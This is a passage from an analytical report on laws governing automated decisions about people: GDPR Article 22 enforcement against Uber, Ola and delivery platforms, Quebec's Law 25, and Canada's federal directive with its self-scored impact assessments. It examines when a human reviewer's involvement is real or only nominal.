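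Ola gave each driver a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". The District Court treated both as profiling, but did not find that they led to automated decisions with significant effects. It ruled against Ola on deductions from drivers' earnings for rides that the software classified as invalid, because no human took part in those decisions. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes the 2021 rulings as the first in which a court recognised a GDPR right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. On appeal, the drivers also won on the fraud score and the earning profile, which Ola used in allocating work.

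A later collective action goes beyond requests for information. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, a Dutch foundation claims that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation breach Article 22. It sues for drivers in seven countries, including the Netherlands, France and the UK, and wants Uber to stop the practices and pay compensation. The consultancy Oxera estimated for the foundation that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset had come to earn less per hour, with an average loss of 7,508 euros a year. These figures are relevant to whether the effects are significant, but they are a claimant's preliminary estimates, not court findings. The main dispute seems unlikely to be whether a human decides, and Uber could still argue that automation is necessary for its contracts with drivers.

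### The 825 million euro fine

On 21 August 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, announced that it had fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The European Data Protection Board published a summary of the decision on 8 October. The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022. It began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a French human rights organisation submitted to the French regulator, the CNIL, in 2020. The AP took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

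The AP found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares. It also deactivated the accounts of drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP classed these as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention". The decisions significantly affected drivers, who could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

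In the 2023 appeal, the Court of Appeal considered whether employees had done enough before Uber permanently deactivated drivers over alleged fraud. The AP's finding on fraud instead concerned the temporary suspensions, which the software imposed without waiting for an employee. A careful investigation in Krakow could have made a later permanent deactivation a human decision, but not a suspension already in force.

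According to the published findings, the AP fined Uber for decisions that had no human involvement. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) therefore overstates the connection when it presents the fine as enforcement of the AP's recent guidance work. That work includes a 2025 draft on what makes human intervention meaningful, under which rubber-stamping does not count, but in Uber's case there was no intervention to assess. The 2023 judgment remains the better guide for a company whose employees do look at cases, even briefly.

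Some of the fine may not relate to Article 22. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions, in breach of Article 13 of the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists both infringements but gives a single amount, and PPC Land confirms that the published summary does not divide it. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*, mentions only the suspensions. The fine shows that a regulator will impose a very large penalty in a case centred on automated decisions, but not how much a breach of Article 22 alone would cost.

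Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies included human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The last claim contradicts the AP's finding about drivers with persistently low ratings. If the judges have to resolve the contradiction, Uber will need evidence of what its employees did in individual cases, which it lacked in 2023.

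Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine would come to about 6.5 million euros for each of them. But the count of 126 covers only one of the years in question and excludes drivers Uber temporarily suspended over suspected fraud, probably a much larger group. The AP has not published a total, so Uber's argument is difficult to judge.

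The temporary suspensions may be the weaker part of the AP's case. In 2021 the District Court did not consider a temporary block significant, and Uber's statement that suspensions were usually brief suggests it may argue the same. But losing a week's income can badly hurt a driver who depends on Uber for the rent. The length of the suspensions could matter a great deal on appeal. It is also unclear whether Uber relied on one of Article 22's exceptions. The AP's announcement does not include this information, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026).

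PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half of the 4% maximum. At that rate, an employer with a turnover of 1 billion euros would be fined about 18.5 million euros. In the earlier cost model, nominal sign-off cost the employer about 289,000 euros a year less than compliance, or 1.4 million over five years. If a single fine covered all five years, nominal sign-off would save money on average as long as the chance of that fine was below about 8%. Uber's fine came roughly six years after the complaint and may be overturned on appeal. PPC Land cites an analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced by May 2026. A company that expects delays and reductions will give less weight to the possible fine.

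Newer legislation avoids much of the argument about "solely" in account deactivations. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Its rules on automated decision-making also cover systems that only support decisions, so Uber could no longer escape them by pointing to its Krakow team. Companies and workers could still dispute whether an employee who approves the software's recommendation has taken the decision, so evidence of real review will remain important.

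### Delivery riders in Italy and jobseekers in Austria

In 2021 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined Foodinho, a subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, 2.6 million euros. Foodinho's software gave riders an "excellence score", and riders with higher scores could book shifts earlier. The Garante accepted that the contract exception could apply, but found that Foodinho had not given riders the safeguards it requires, including human intervention on request.

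The Garante fined Foodinho another 5 million euros in 2024, after an investigation it had opened when a rider died in a road accident while making a delivery. After his death, Foodinho's system sent his account a standard message saying it was being deactivated for failure to comply with the contract. It is hard to believe that anyone who knew the circumstances had approved the deactivation, although even a conscientious reviewer can miss a single bad result. Absurd results like this can give an investigator a reason to examine the whole process, even before the company hands over its logs.

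In 2021 the Garante also fined Deliveroo's Italian business 2.5 million euros, partly for lacking the safeguards that Article 22 requires. A court in Bologna had already examined the company's shift-booking system under discrimination law in December 2020. The system lowered a rider's reliability rating for missing a booked shift without cancelling in time, whether the rider had overslept, fallen ill or gone on strike. The court found this discriminatory because it treated legally protected reasons for absence like any other. The court didn't need to decide whether the system was "solely" automated. The same approach is useful in a case under Article 22, because if a process never collects the reasons for an absence, a reviewer who relies on its data can't take them into account.

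Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups with high, medium and low prospects. The groups influenced what support people would receive. The AMS said that its advisers could change the classification and would make the final decision. The data protection authority nevertheless prohibited the system in August 2020, before its planned national launch.

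The Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition that December, relying on the advisers' role. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set that decision aside. It held that the calculated chances might still determine the classification in practice, even though advisers had the formal power to decide, so the lower court had to examine how much influence the calculated chances had.

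The AMS case is harder to assess on evidence than Uber's because the dispute began before the system was in regular national use. The instructions to question the algorithm are relevant, but they only show how the AMS wanted its advisers to behave. A trial could show more, for example by having advisers classify the same jobseekers with and without the algorithm's estimate. If their classifications moved strongly towards the estimate when they saw it, the advisers' final say would offer less protection than the instructions suggest.

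### Facts that distinguish real review from a signature

Together, the cases and guidelines point to six facts about a claimed review. The records in the last column are examples of what could persuade a court, not legal requirements.

| Fact | Why it matters to authorities | Records that could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | The EU guidelines expect reviewers to consider all the relevant data, which takes time | Logs of when reviewers opened each file, which documents they read and when they decided |
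| Override rate | In SCHUFA, it mattered how often banks followed a low score; the AP's draft expects reviewers to overrule software when warranted | The share of results that reviewers changed, their reasons, and how many known errors they caught |
| Training | Uber did not make clear what qualifications and knowledge its Krakow employees had | Job requirements, course materials and tests on realistic cases |
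| Access to data | Uber's drivers could not give their side, and Deliveroo's system ignored the reasons for absences | The file as the reviewer saw it, including the person's own account and any evidence against the software's result |
| Authority | The guidelines require power to change the decision, but the AMS case shows that formal power may not be enough | Written powers, and examples of reversals that managers let stand |
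| Records | Uber gave the Court of Appeal no examples or numbers of drivers its team had contacted | Notes that reviewers wrote at the time, linked to the software's output and the final decision |

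## Quebec's Law 25: decisions based exclusively on automated processing

Quebec's rules on automated decisions took effect on 22 September 2023 as part of Law 25, a reform of the province's privacy statutes that the legislature passed in 2021 as Bill 64. Whereas Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that a computer makes alone, Quebec's rules only require organisations to tell people that a computer decided and to explain the result if they ask. An organisation that adds a clerk to the process can therefore avoid only these duties.

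### Sections 12.1 and 65.2

Section 12.1 of the private-sector act covers any enterprise that uses personal information to make a decision "fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé" (based exclusively on automated processing) of that information. The enterprise must tell the person that the decision was made this way by the time it announces the decision, and a sentence in a refusal letter is enough.

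If the person asks, the enterprise must tell them what personal information it used, the reasons and the main factors and parameters behind the decision, and that they have the right to have the information corrected. It must also let the person submit observations to an employee who can review the decision. The section doesn't require this employee to reconsider the case from scratch or reply by a deadline.

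Section 65.2 of Quebec's access-to-information act puts the same duties on public bodies. Bill 64 originally let people submit observations only in the private sector, as the Ligue des droits et libertés (2020), a civil liberties group, pointed out. Legislators extended this to public bodies before passing the bill. The group still considers section 65.2 "nettement insuffisant" (clearly inadequate). In its *États généraux de la fonction publique du Québec* (2024), it objects that people can't refuse an automated decision, and that telling them the main factors in their own case doesn't make the system transparent to the public.

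The law can apply even when the software is simple, so Quebec avoids disputes about what counts as AI. Caron's *Law 25*, an article for the accounting firm Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton, gives the example of a program that rejects CVs with too few years of experience.

A company that fails to give the notice or the chance to submit observations risks an administrative penalty of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Penal fines can reach 25 million dollars or 4% for other breaches, such as defying an order from the regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information. People can also claim punitive damages of at least 1,000 dollars if a breach injured them and was intentional or grossly negligent, according to the law firm BLG's compliance guide, *Québec Privacy Law Reform* (2022). If 5,000 refused borrowers each won such a claim, the lender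 would owe at least 5 million dollars. But each would have to show that the missing notice injured them, which is hard for someone the lender would have refused anyway.

The maximum penalties are a poor guide to what a company should expect to pay. BLG explains that the regulator must send a notice of non-compliance before it imposes an administrative penalty, and that the company can offer an undertaking. The regulator also considers the company's cooperation and ability to pay. A company caught for the first time could probably avoid a large penalty by promising to notify people of automated decisions in future.

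### How the trigger differs from Article 22

Section 12.1 does not require a decision to have legal or similarly significant effects, as Article 22 does. Read literally, it would cover a shop whose software denies a customer a discount voucher. Some of the guidance adds a threshold. IAB Canada (2022), the trade association for online advertising, considers it reasonable to focus on decisions with a "material, direct or significant impact". Its members have an interest in that reading, because software chooses most of the adverts people see online. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*, a guide to section 65.2 for public bodies, requires only that the decision will have effects on the person, such as the refusal of a loan or a job application. The government's threshold seems closer to the statute, since a choice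 that affects no one is hardly a decision about a person.

Quebec's law and the GDPR both apply only to personal information, but Quebec's section covers decisions based exclusively on automated processing *of such information*. An insurer that combines an applicant's claims history with public flood maps might argue that its decision is not based exclusively on personal information. A court would probably reject this argument, because nearly every automated system uses some other data and the section would then cover almost nothing. Article 22 of the GDPR leaves less room for the argument because it refers simply to "automated processing".

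The difference between "exclusively" in Law 25 and "solely" in the GDPR is weak evidence that Quebec wanted its law to cover fewer decisions than the GDPR. "Exclusively" may sound stricter in English, but the French versions of both laws use "exclusivement", and the English and French texts of Quebec's statutes are equally official. The Ligue des droits et libertés, in its brief on Bill 64, described Article 22 of the GDPR with the phrase "fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé", which is exactly the phrase in the bill.

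Quebec's drafters most likely borrowed the European phrase, although this is an inference from the wording, not a documented reason. The Ligue criticised the bill's automated-decision rules for lacking a right to object and a strong right to contest, but it did not ask for the rules to cover partly automated decisions too. That broader coverage is simple to express in French. Canada's federal directive covers decisions based "complètement ou en partie" (wholly or partly) on automated processing, in the words of the Secrétariat du Conseil du Trésor du Canada's *Guide sur la portée de la Directive sur la prise de décisions* (2024).

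The French text may also be broader than the English about who makes the decision. The English covers an enterprise that uses personal information "to render a decision". The French covers one that uses it "afin que soit rendue une décision" (so that a decision is made), without specifying who makes it. A borrower could argue that this includes a credit agency that calculates a score for a bank to apply automatically. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result by treating the score itself as a decision. A Quebec court could find that reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

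### Whether a clerk's approval counts

Read literally, "exclusively" could exclude from section 12.1 any decision in which a person took part, however briefly. On that reading, a clerk who clicks "approve" on every refusal would take the whole process outside the section. IAB Canada suggests, as a best practice, that companies consider telling people more about automated processing in general, especially when it can affect them directly. How "exclusively" is read matters less for companies that follow this suggestion.

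The government interprets the section more broadly in its guide, which counts a decision as exclusively automated if it is made "sans qu'une intervention humaine y ait de répercussions réelles" (without human intervention having any real effect on it). A clerk who approves everything has no real effect, so the duties still apply. Caron agrees that "automatic validation" by someone without real decision-making power is not enough. This test is close to the European regulators' test for token involvement, but it gives much less detail about what a reviewer must do.

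The government's reading better fits the section's purpose, which is to let people know when software has decided something about them, and makes the exemption harder to abuse. But the guide is written for public bodies and does not bind the courts or the regulator. A company could argue that "exclusively" is a strong word, and that if the legislature had wanted to exclude token approval, it could have said so.

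Neither the guide nor Caron cites a decision that applies section 12.1 or 65.2, so the word is best treated as untested. The Commission d'accès à l'information has ruled on a public body's data tool, but it examined only how the body collected and used personal information while developing the tool. Development had ended by March 2022, well before section 65.2 took effect.

### A loan refusal with and without a clerk

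Suppose a lender's software refuses a woman's loan application because her file shows three late payments. If the software sends the refusal itself, the lender must tell her in the letter that the decision was exclusively automated. She asks for the reasons, learns about the late payments and sees that one belongs to someone else with the same name. She has the record corrected and explains the mistake to an employee, who can approve the loan.

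Suppose a clerk spends ten seconds on the file and clicks "approve refusal". On the literal reading, the lender no longer has to tell the applicant about the software, give reasons or offer her anyone to talk to. She can still ask to see and correct the personal information the lender holds, because those rights don't depend on section 12.1. A separate rule may also require the lender to tell her, when it collects her information, that it uses profiling technology. But nothing in the refusal letter prompts her to look for a mistake. On the government's reading, she keeps all her rights under section 12.1 but may never learn that she has them.

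The lender saves little in staff time. Suppose it refuses 20,000 applications a year and pays its clerks 40 dollars an hour. If 2% of the people it refuses ask for an explanation or submit observations, and each case takes half an hour, complying costs 8,000 dollars a year in staff time. Having clerks click on every refusal costs about 2,200 dollars, so the lender saves less than 6,000 dollars, plus whatever it would have spent on making its software explainable. The saving on software could be much larger, particularly if the lender bought it from a vendor and doesn't know how it works.

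Reviewing every refusal properly, at ten minutes each, would cost about 133,000 dollars. No lender would pay that just to avoid duties that cost 8,000 dollars. Under Article 22, proper review can be worth the cost because it can lift a ban. Quebec's exemption only removes those duties, so organisations have a small incentive to add a careless review but almost none to add a careful one.

Real review also ends the duties, so the definition leaves a gap even when nobody is trying to avoid it. If the clerk reads the whole file, agrees with the software and refuses the loan, the applicant has no right to an explanation under section 12.1, even if the software's recommendation strongly influenced the clerk. The applicant has had a fairer hearing than someone whom the software refused alone, but may find out less about the reasons.

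### What the regulator has proposed

In 2025, the Commission d'accès à l'information recommended transparency duties that would also cover partly automated decisions. It made the recommendation in a submission to Quebec's Ministry of Labour on AI at work, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *New guidance from Quebec signals future direction for AI*. The Commission wanted employers to disclose any plan to use "partially or fully automated decisions" as soon as it was confirmed. It also recommended an algorithmic impact assessment, with mandatory employee involvement, for any system that makes such decisions. Employers would have to explain in their privacy policies which AI tools they use, who supplies them and how the results feed into decisions.

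Under these proposals, an employer could not avoid disclosure by adding a recruiter who confirms a ranking. But the recommendations are not binding. Julie Himo, a partner at the law firm Torys, told Canadian HR Reporter that the regulator was encouraging employers to go further than current legislation requires. The article gives no test for how much a person must do before a decision stops being fully automated. Such a test would matter less if disclosure also covered partly automated decisions.

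*Transparence et vie privée* (2026), a five-year review of Quebec's privacy and access laws by the regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, reached the National Assembly on 11 June 2026. It makes 74 recommendations, but none of those on personal information would extend section 12.1 beyond "exclusively" automated decisions.

The review criticises the approach behind such rules because procedural requirements can heavily burden low-risk practices while letting risky ones continue as long as organisations follow the procedure. It also doubts that individual control, such as the right to receive information and act on it, protects people well enough when organisations hold far more power. The loan example illustrates both concerns, since section 12.1 relies on the applicant to find the mistake, and a clerk's click may keep her from looking for it.

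Several of the recommendations would make the word "exclusively" less important without changing it. Organisations would have to add an algorithmic impact analysis to their privacy assessment for any AI system intended for automated decision-making about people. The recommendation does not limit this to exclusively automated decisions, but it does not define "automated decision-making". Public bodies would have to publish information about each AI system they plan or use, regardless of who takes the final decision, and a central register would list their algorithms.

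The regulator also wants the law to state that inferences from profiling are personal information, and to extend organisations' duty to inform people so that it covers creating these inferences. The lender might then have to tell the applicant that it had predicted she would not repay, even if a clerk approved the refusal. But she might still not learn that the prediction was the reason for the refusal.

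## Canada's federal directive: systems that assist or replace judgment

The Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists human judgment as well as technology that replaces it. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the public service, issued the directive under the Financial Administration Act, and it took effect in April 2019. It is an internal policy, not a statute. A Quebec lender might avoid Law 25's rules on "exclusively" automated decisions by having a clerk approve every refusal, but a federal department can't avoid the directive that way. A department that wants fewer duties has to rely on one of the directive's other limits or give its own system a lower risk score.

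### Why the officer's decision does not matter

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive covers any system that a department uses to make "an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". The UK Home Office argued that its visa tool sorted applications without deciding them. That argument would be hard to make under the Canadian wording, because a score is an assessment even if an officer makes the decision that follows.

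Under the Government of Canada's scope guide, software partly automates a decision if it gives the officer information, if its analysis influences the officer, or if it makes one of several smaller decisions that lead to the final one. Suppose a department uses three programs on applications for a disability benefit. One summarises the medical records, another scores the likelihood of fraud, and the third recommends approval or refusal. An officer then spends an hour reading the whole file before deciding. That review would probably take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the Canadian directive would apply to all three programs even if the officer rejected every recommendation.

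One reason to cover even careful reviews is that officers may defer to the software, as the European Commission feared in 1992. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked on AI policy at the Secretariat, raise the same concern in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, which they wrote for consultation.

The word "assists" needs some limit, because even a word processor assists an officer. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation on the third review, most stakeholders agreed that the directive should cover any automated system that could influence an administrative decision, but clarifying what counts as "supporting" a decision was a main theme. The Government of Canada published the scope guide in June 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect. Under the guide, whether the directive applies depends on how a tool is used. It does not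 apply when an employee asks a chatbot to summarise a news article for colleagues, but it does when an officer uses the same chatbot to summarise an applicant's file before deciding on a benefit. Simple programmed rules also count if they replace judgment, even though they are not AI.

The directive originally covered only services to people outside the government. Bitar and colleagues explain that revelations about AI in government hiring added to calls for a wider scope. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended it to internal services such as hiring, performance management and security screening of employees.

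The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat revised the directive again in June 2025. Its consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the "assists or replaces" wording and mainly changed departments' duties. It would require departments to tell people about automation even at the lowest impact level, and to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which a human overrode the software. Override records would give investigators the kind of evidence that Uber did not give the Amsterdam Court of Appeal.

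According to IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List*, the adopted version of the directive requires assessments before launch, public explanations, monitoring for bias and human rights effects, and specific measures on recourse and documentation. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into line, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on managing AI risk under Canadian rules.

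### The remaining exits

The directive's scope still has several limits, most of which depend on facts that are easier to check than how carefully an officer read a file.

The directive covers only administrative decisions, so research and programme evaluation fall outside it. Launching an investigation into someone's conduct is an administrative decision, so a department can't exempt a list of suspicious claimants by calling it research if officers use the list to choose whom to investigate. The guide refers departments to their own lawyers in unclear cases.

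Software is also outside the directive if it only calculates or applies "straightforward criteria as defined in laws or regulations". A program that sorts applications by age and province of residence is exempt on this ground, but one that sorts them by a machine's estimate of their complexity is not. A criterion set out in a regulation can still require judgment. For example, Canada's immigration regulations require visitors to establish that they will leave at the end of their stay. Predicting whether someone will leave takes judgment, so a program that does this would be covered.

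A department can honestly avoid the directive by confining its software to clear rules. But simple software can still do a lot of damage. A program with a faulty formula could underpay 50,000 people every month, and the directive's testing requirements would not apply to it because applying a formula takes no judgment.

Research and testing are exempt until a system goes into production. A system labelled a pilot is still covered if its results contribute to decisions about real people, even a small number.

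The date exemption is easier to stretch. A system from before April 2020 stays outside the directive unless the department significantly modifies it, for example by upgrading its analysis or using it on a new group of people. Security patches do not count as significant, nor does retraining a model on new data if its analytical capabilities stay much the same. A department could retrain a 2019 fraud model every year and keep it exempt as long as the department judged that the model's capabilities had not really changed, even if the model now flagged quite different people. The exemption also gives departments a reason to keep old software.

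According to the guide, the directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, or the Invest in Canada Hub, because of the statutes that govern them. It also excludes the Canadian Armed Forces, although it covers the Department of National Defence. These exclusions are gaps in coverage rather than avoidance, but they can be large. For example, the guide's list of covered software includes systems that estimate the probability that a financial transaction is fraudulent, but the tax agency could use such a system without following the rules that bind other departments.

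The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed ending a different exclusion, the one for Agents of Parliament such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

National security systems are also exempt. The guide encourages departments to follow as many of the requirements as they can without harming security, and says they can sometimes publish an assessment safely. It matters a great deal which systems qualify for the exemption. The guide lists facial recognition used to pick people out for extra scrutiny as a covered use, but the same software could be exempt as part of a national security system.

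A department that is covered but cannot comply may ask the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board for an exception. It must identify the requirement, explain the problem and get two senior officials to approve the request. This process leaves a record, whereas a department that quietly decides an old system has not "significantly" changed may not leave one.

### Self-scoring: a second trigger inside the first

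Once the directive applies, a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment determines how much a department has to do. The department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the final result. On the government's current scale, the risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage scored, after any discount, determines the impact level. The table combines the current score ranges with some of the main duties in the directive's 2023 text.

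| Impact level | Score | Outside expert review | Final decision | Approval before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may decide | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

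The 2024 draft still required a human to make the decision at impact levels III and IV. It added that humans must review the software's results for accuracy and appropriateness, a requirement aimed at people who approve results without properly checking them. It would also have required an assistant deputy minister, a senior official, to approve systems at levels I and II. According to the government's October 2025 instructions for the assessment, human involvement still increases with the impact level.

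The difference between levels II and III matters most for avoidance, because a department can escape the duty to have a human decide by getting its score down to 50%. Under Article 22, by contrast, an organisation escapes the law by adding a human.

The questionnaire offers one way to do this openly. Its questions on mitigation are worth up to 75 points. A department that earns at least 80% of them, which is 60 points, can deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose the disability benefit software scores 88 of the 169 risk points, or 52%. That is level III, so an officer must take every final decision. With 60 mitigation points, the score becomes

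52% × (1 − 0.15) = 44.2%

The software is now at level II and may refuse people by itself. With 59 mitigation points, the department would get no reduction in the risk score, and the software would stay at level III. The same reduction moves any system with a risk score between 51% and about 58% from level III to level II, and any system between 76% and about 88% from level IV to level III.

There is a good case for the discount because it rewards departments for precautions that make a system safer, such as audit trails, bias checks and a proper appeals process. These precautions do not replace a human decision, though. An audit trail helps someone work out later why the software refused an applicant, but the applicant has gone without the benefit in the meantime. A department can also earn the discount without scoring any points for consultation, because the other mitigation questions are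 worth 65 points.

The treatment of missing information is harder to defend. The instructions tell officials who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because it makes the discount harder to get, but for risk questions it means that not knowing about a risk lowers the score. The benefit software would need to lose only four of its 88 risk points to fall to 49.7% and level II, without any discount. Risk questions carry an average of 2.6 points each, so two answers of "unknown" could be enough. A department that bought its software from a secretive vendor may not know how it works, and this rule gives the department a reason not to find out.

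The weighting might also give a crude program that can ruin someone's life a lower level than a sophisticated one with milder effects. Questions about data carry 55 points, compared with 52 for the system's impact on people and other interests. A system with the maximum score for both its impact and the type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need another 27 from other questions, such as those about data and the algorithm, to reach level III. Most systems with serious effects probably get those points, because they use a lot of personal data.

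Departments score their own systems, subject to some checks. They may have to produce documents to support their answers, and outsiders can read the published results. From level II upwards, at least one expert must review the system. The 2024 draft would have the experts review the assessment as well. But level I requires no expert review, so a department that wrongly puts its system there also avoids the people most likely to notice the mistake.

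### Visa triage and Chinook

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the immigration department, has published an assessment of its software for visitor visa applications from abroad. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the software sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Officers make all the refusals, and they check the admissibility, a separate requirement, of every applicant the software finds eligible. According to the assessment, officers do not see the software's rules or its analysis of an application. This is a sensible way to keep them from deferring to the software, although they may be able to guess that an application is a harder case if the software has not found the applicant eligible.

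The Home Office's defence would not have put this software outside the directive's scope, but IRCC used a similar argument to justify its score. IRCC rated the system's effect on individual rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only sorts applications and makes only positive decisions. The overall result was level II.

IRCC has a point, since nobody is refused a visa solely because of the software, but sorting applications can still affect how long people wait. Automatic approvals might free officers to handle the other applications sooner, or complex cases might sit at the back of the queue. The published assessment gives few details about how sorting affects processing, partly because only nine of the form's 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer.

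Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from Canadian immigration forums on Reddit to see what applicants experience. Roughly 5% fell into groups directly about visitor visas. In these, people worried about delays, guessed at the reasons for refusals and compared official processing times with their own. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would hurt their future chances. The posts are good evidence that delays and refusals matter a great deal to applicants, but they do not show that the software caused any of them, and the posters are not a representative sample. They make IRCC's score of "little to no impact" look like a narrow judgment about what counts as an impact, though they do not prove the score wrong.

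The expert review did not settle this either, because it concentrated on how IRCC built the model rather than on how officers decide or how long applicants wait. Canada's National Research Council, which carried out the review, praised the model's transparency. The model is a decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of simple questions. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

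IRCC has also used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa applications so that officers can decide faster. Immigration lawyers and other critics complained that some officers relied on the condensed information instead of the full application, and that refusals read like standard templates. IRCC replied that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not AI, and that it does not make decisions.

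Neither part of this reply takes Chinook outside the directive, which can cover tools that are not AI and tools that do not make decisions. The scope guide's examples include tools that summarise a client's information. IRCC's stronger argument would be that Chinook only rearranges what is in the file, as a clerk might, and so does not assist judgment. That is plausible if officers go on to read the full application, but much less so if Chinook's summary is most of what they read. IRCC might also rely on the date exemption, since Chinook predates April 2020, but that defence depends on how IRCC has changed the tool since then.

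IRCC was not necessarily trying to avoid the directive. Chinook was about six years old when the government published the guide, and an official could easily have believed that rules on automated decisions did not apply to an Excel tool.

### The AI register and the evidence on compliance

Departments published only five impact assessments between April 2019 and the third review. Bitar and colleagues suggest three reasons, none of which involves deliberate avoidance: the directive did not apply to older systems, the COVID-19 pandemic had diverted staff, and many institutions may not have known about the directive or understood what it covered. Bitar and colleagues worked for the body responsible for the directive, so they may have been inclined towards charitable explanations, but institutions could plausibly have been unaware of a new policy or confused by its unfamiliar definition.

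The government has since published a much larger list of systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat announced this register on 28 November 2025 (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). It leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal institutions. About 39% of the systems, or roughly 160, were in production, and 44% were in development.

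Comparing the five assessments with these 160 systems does not show that almost nobody complies, because the two counts are years apart and cover different things. Many of the registered systems are chatbots, legal research services and other office tools that make no decisions about anyone. Others belong to the Canada Revenue Agency or may predate April 2020. But the directive also covers software that is not AI and so does not belong in the register. If IRCC is right that Chinook is only a spreadsheet tool, it could be subject to the directive and still not belong in the register.

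Das and colleagues also found that 86% of the registered systems were for internal use. These systems may still fall under the directive, because a tool that only employees use can affect the people whose cases they handle. One internal tool highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers. This looks much like the summaries in the scope guide.

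It is less clear whether the directive covers a border agency system that scores courier parcels for risk. The agency could say that the system assesses parcels, not people, although the score can affect the person waiting for the parcel. Another system uses machine learning to predict which employment insurance cases would come out the same if officials recalculated them. This probably counts as assisting judgment because it helps identify which cases need attention, even though it may sound like an exempt calculation.

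The register's descriptions are often too thin to settle such questions. Almost a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses, and few explain how employees should interpret its results. The information fields that Das and colleagues list include the vendor, the users and the system's status, but not whether the directive applies. If departments had to state this for each system, and either link to the assessment or explain why there isn't one, outsiders could see which assessments are missing. The government asked the public to suggest improvements between January and March 2026 and planned to report on the answers that autumn, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

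### Enforcing an internal policy

The directive has nothing like the GDPR's fines. The 2023 text lets the Treasury Board respond to a breach with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. According to Bitar and colleagues, these measures range from training or persuasion to financial penalties for individual officials and limits on an institution's powers. At the time of the third review, the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the directive. The 2024 draft removed the section on consequences only because a broader policy already covered them.

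For a Canadian department, the expected fine is close to zero, so under the earlier cost model it would nearly always do better to ignore the directive. Departments that comply must have other reasons, such as professional duty, legal advice, or fear of embarrassing the minister. These reasons may encourage compliance well for a controversial visa system that lawyers and journalists are watching, but less well for a scoring tool that nobody outside the department has heard of.

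The directive requires departments to offer people who receive a refusal whatever appeal or review applies to the decision. But an applicant who does not know that software scored the file is unlikely to complain about a missing assessment. That leaves much of the work of finding missing assessments to the Secretariat, which both writes the policy and oversees whether departments follow it.

In the fourth review, the Secretariat proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how each system meets the directive and submit it before launch. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview of these summaries. This would make it harder for a department to claim that it had overlooked its duties, but only for systems it had already recognised as covered. The government's current instructions for the impact assessment refer to two reporting requirements where the 2023 text had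 one, so some version of the proposal was probably adopted.

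## The EU AI Act: high-risk systems and the exemption providers grant themselves

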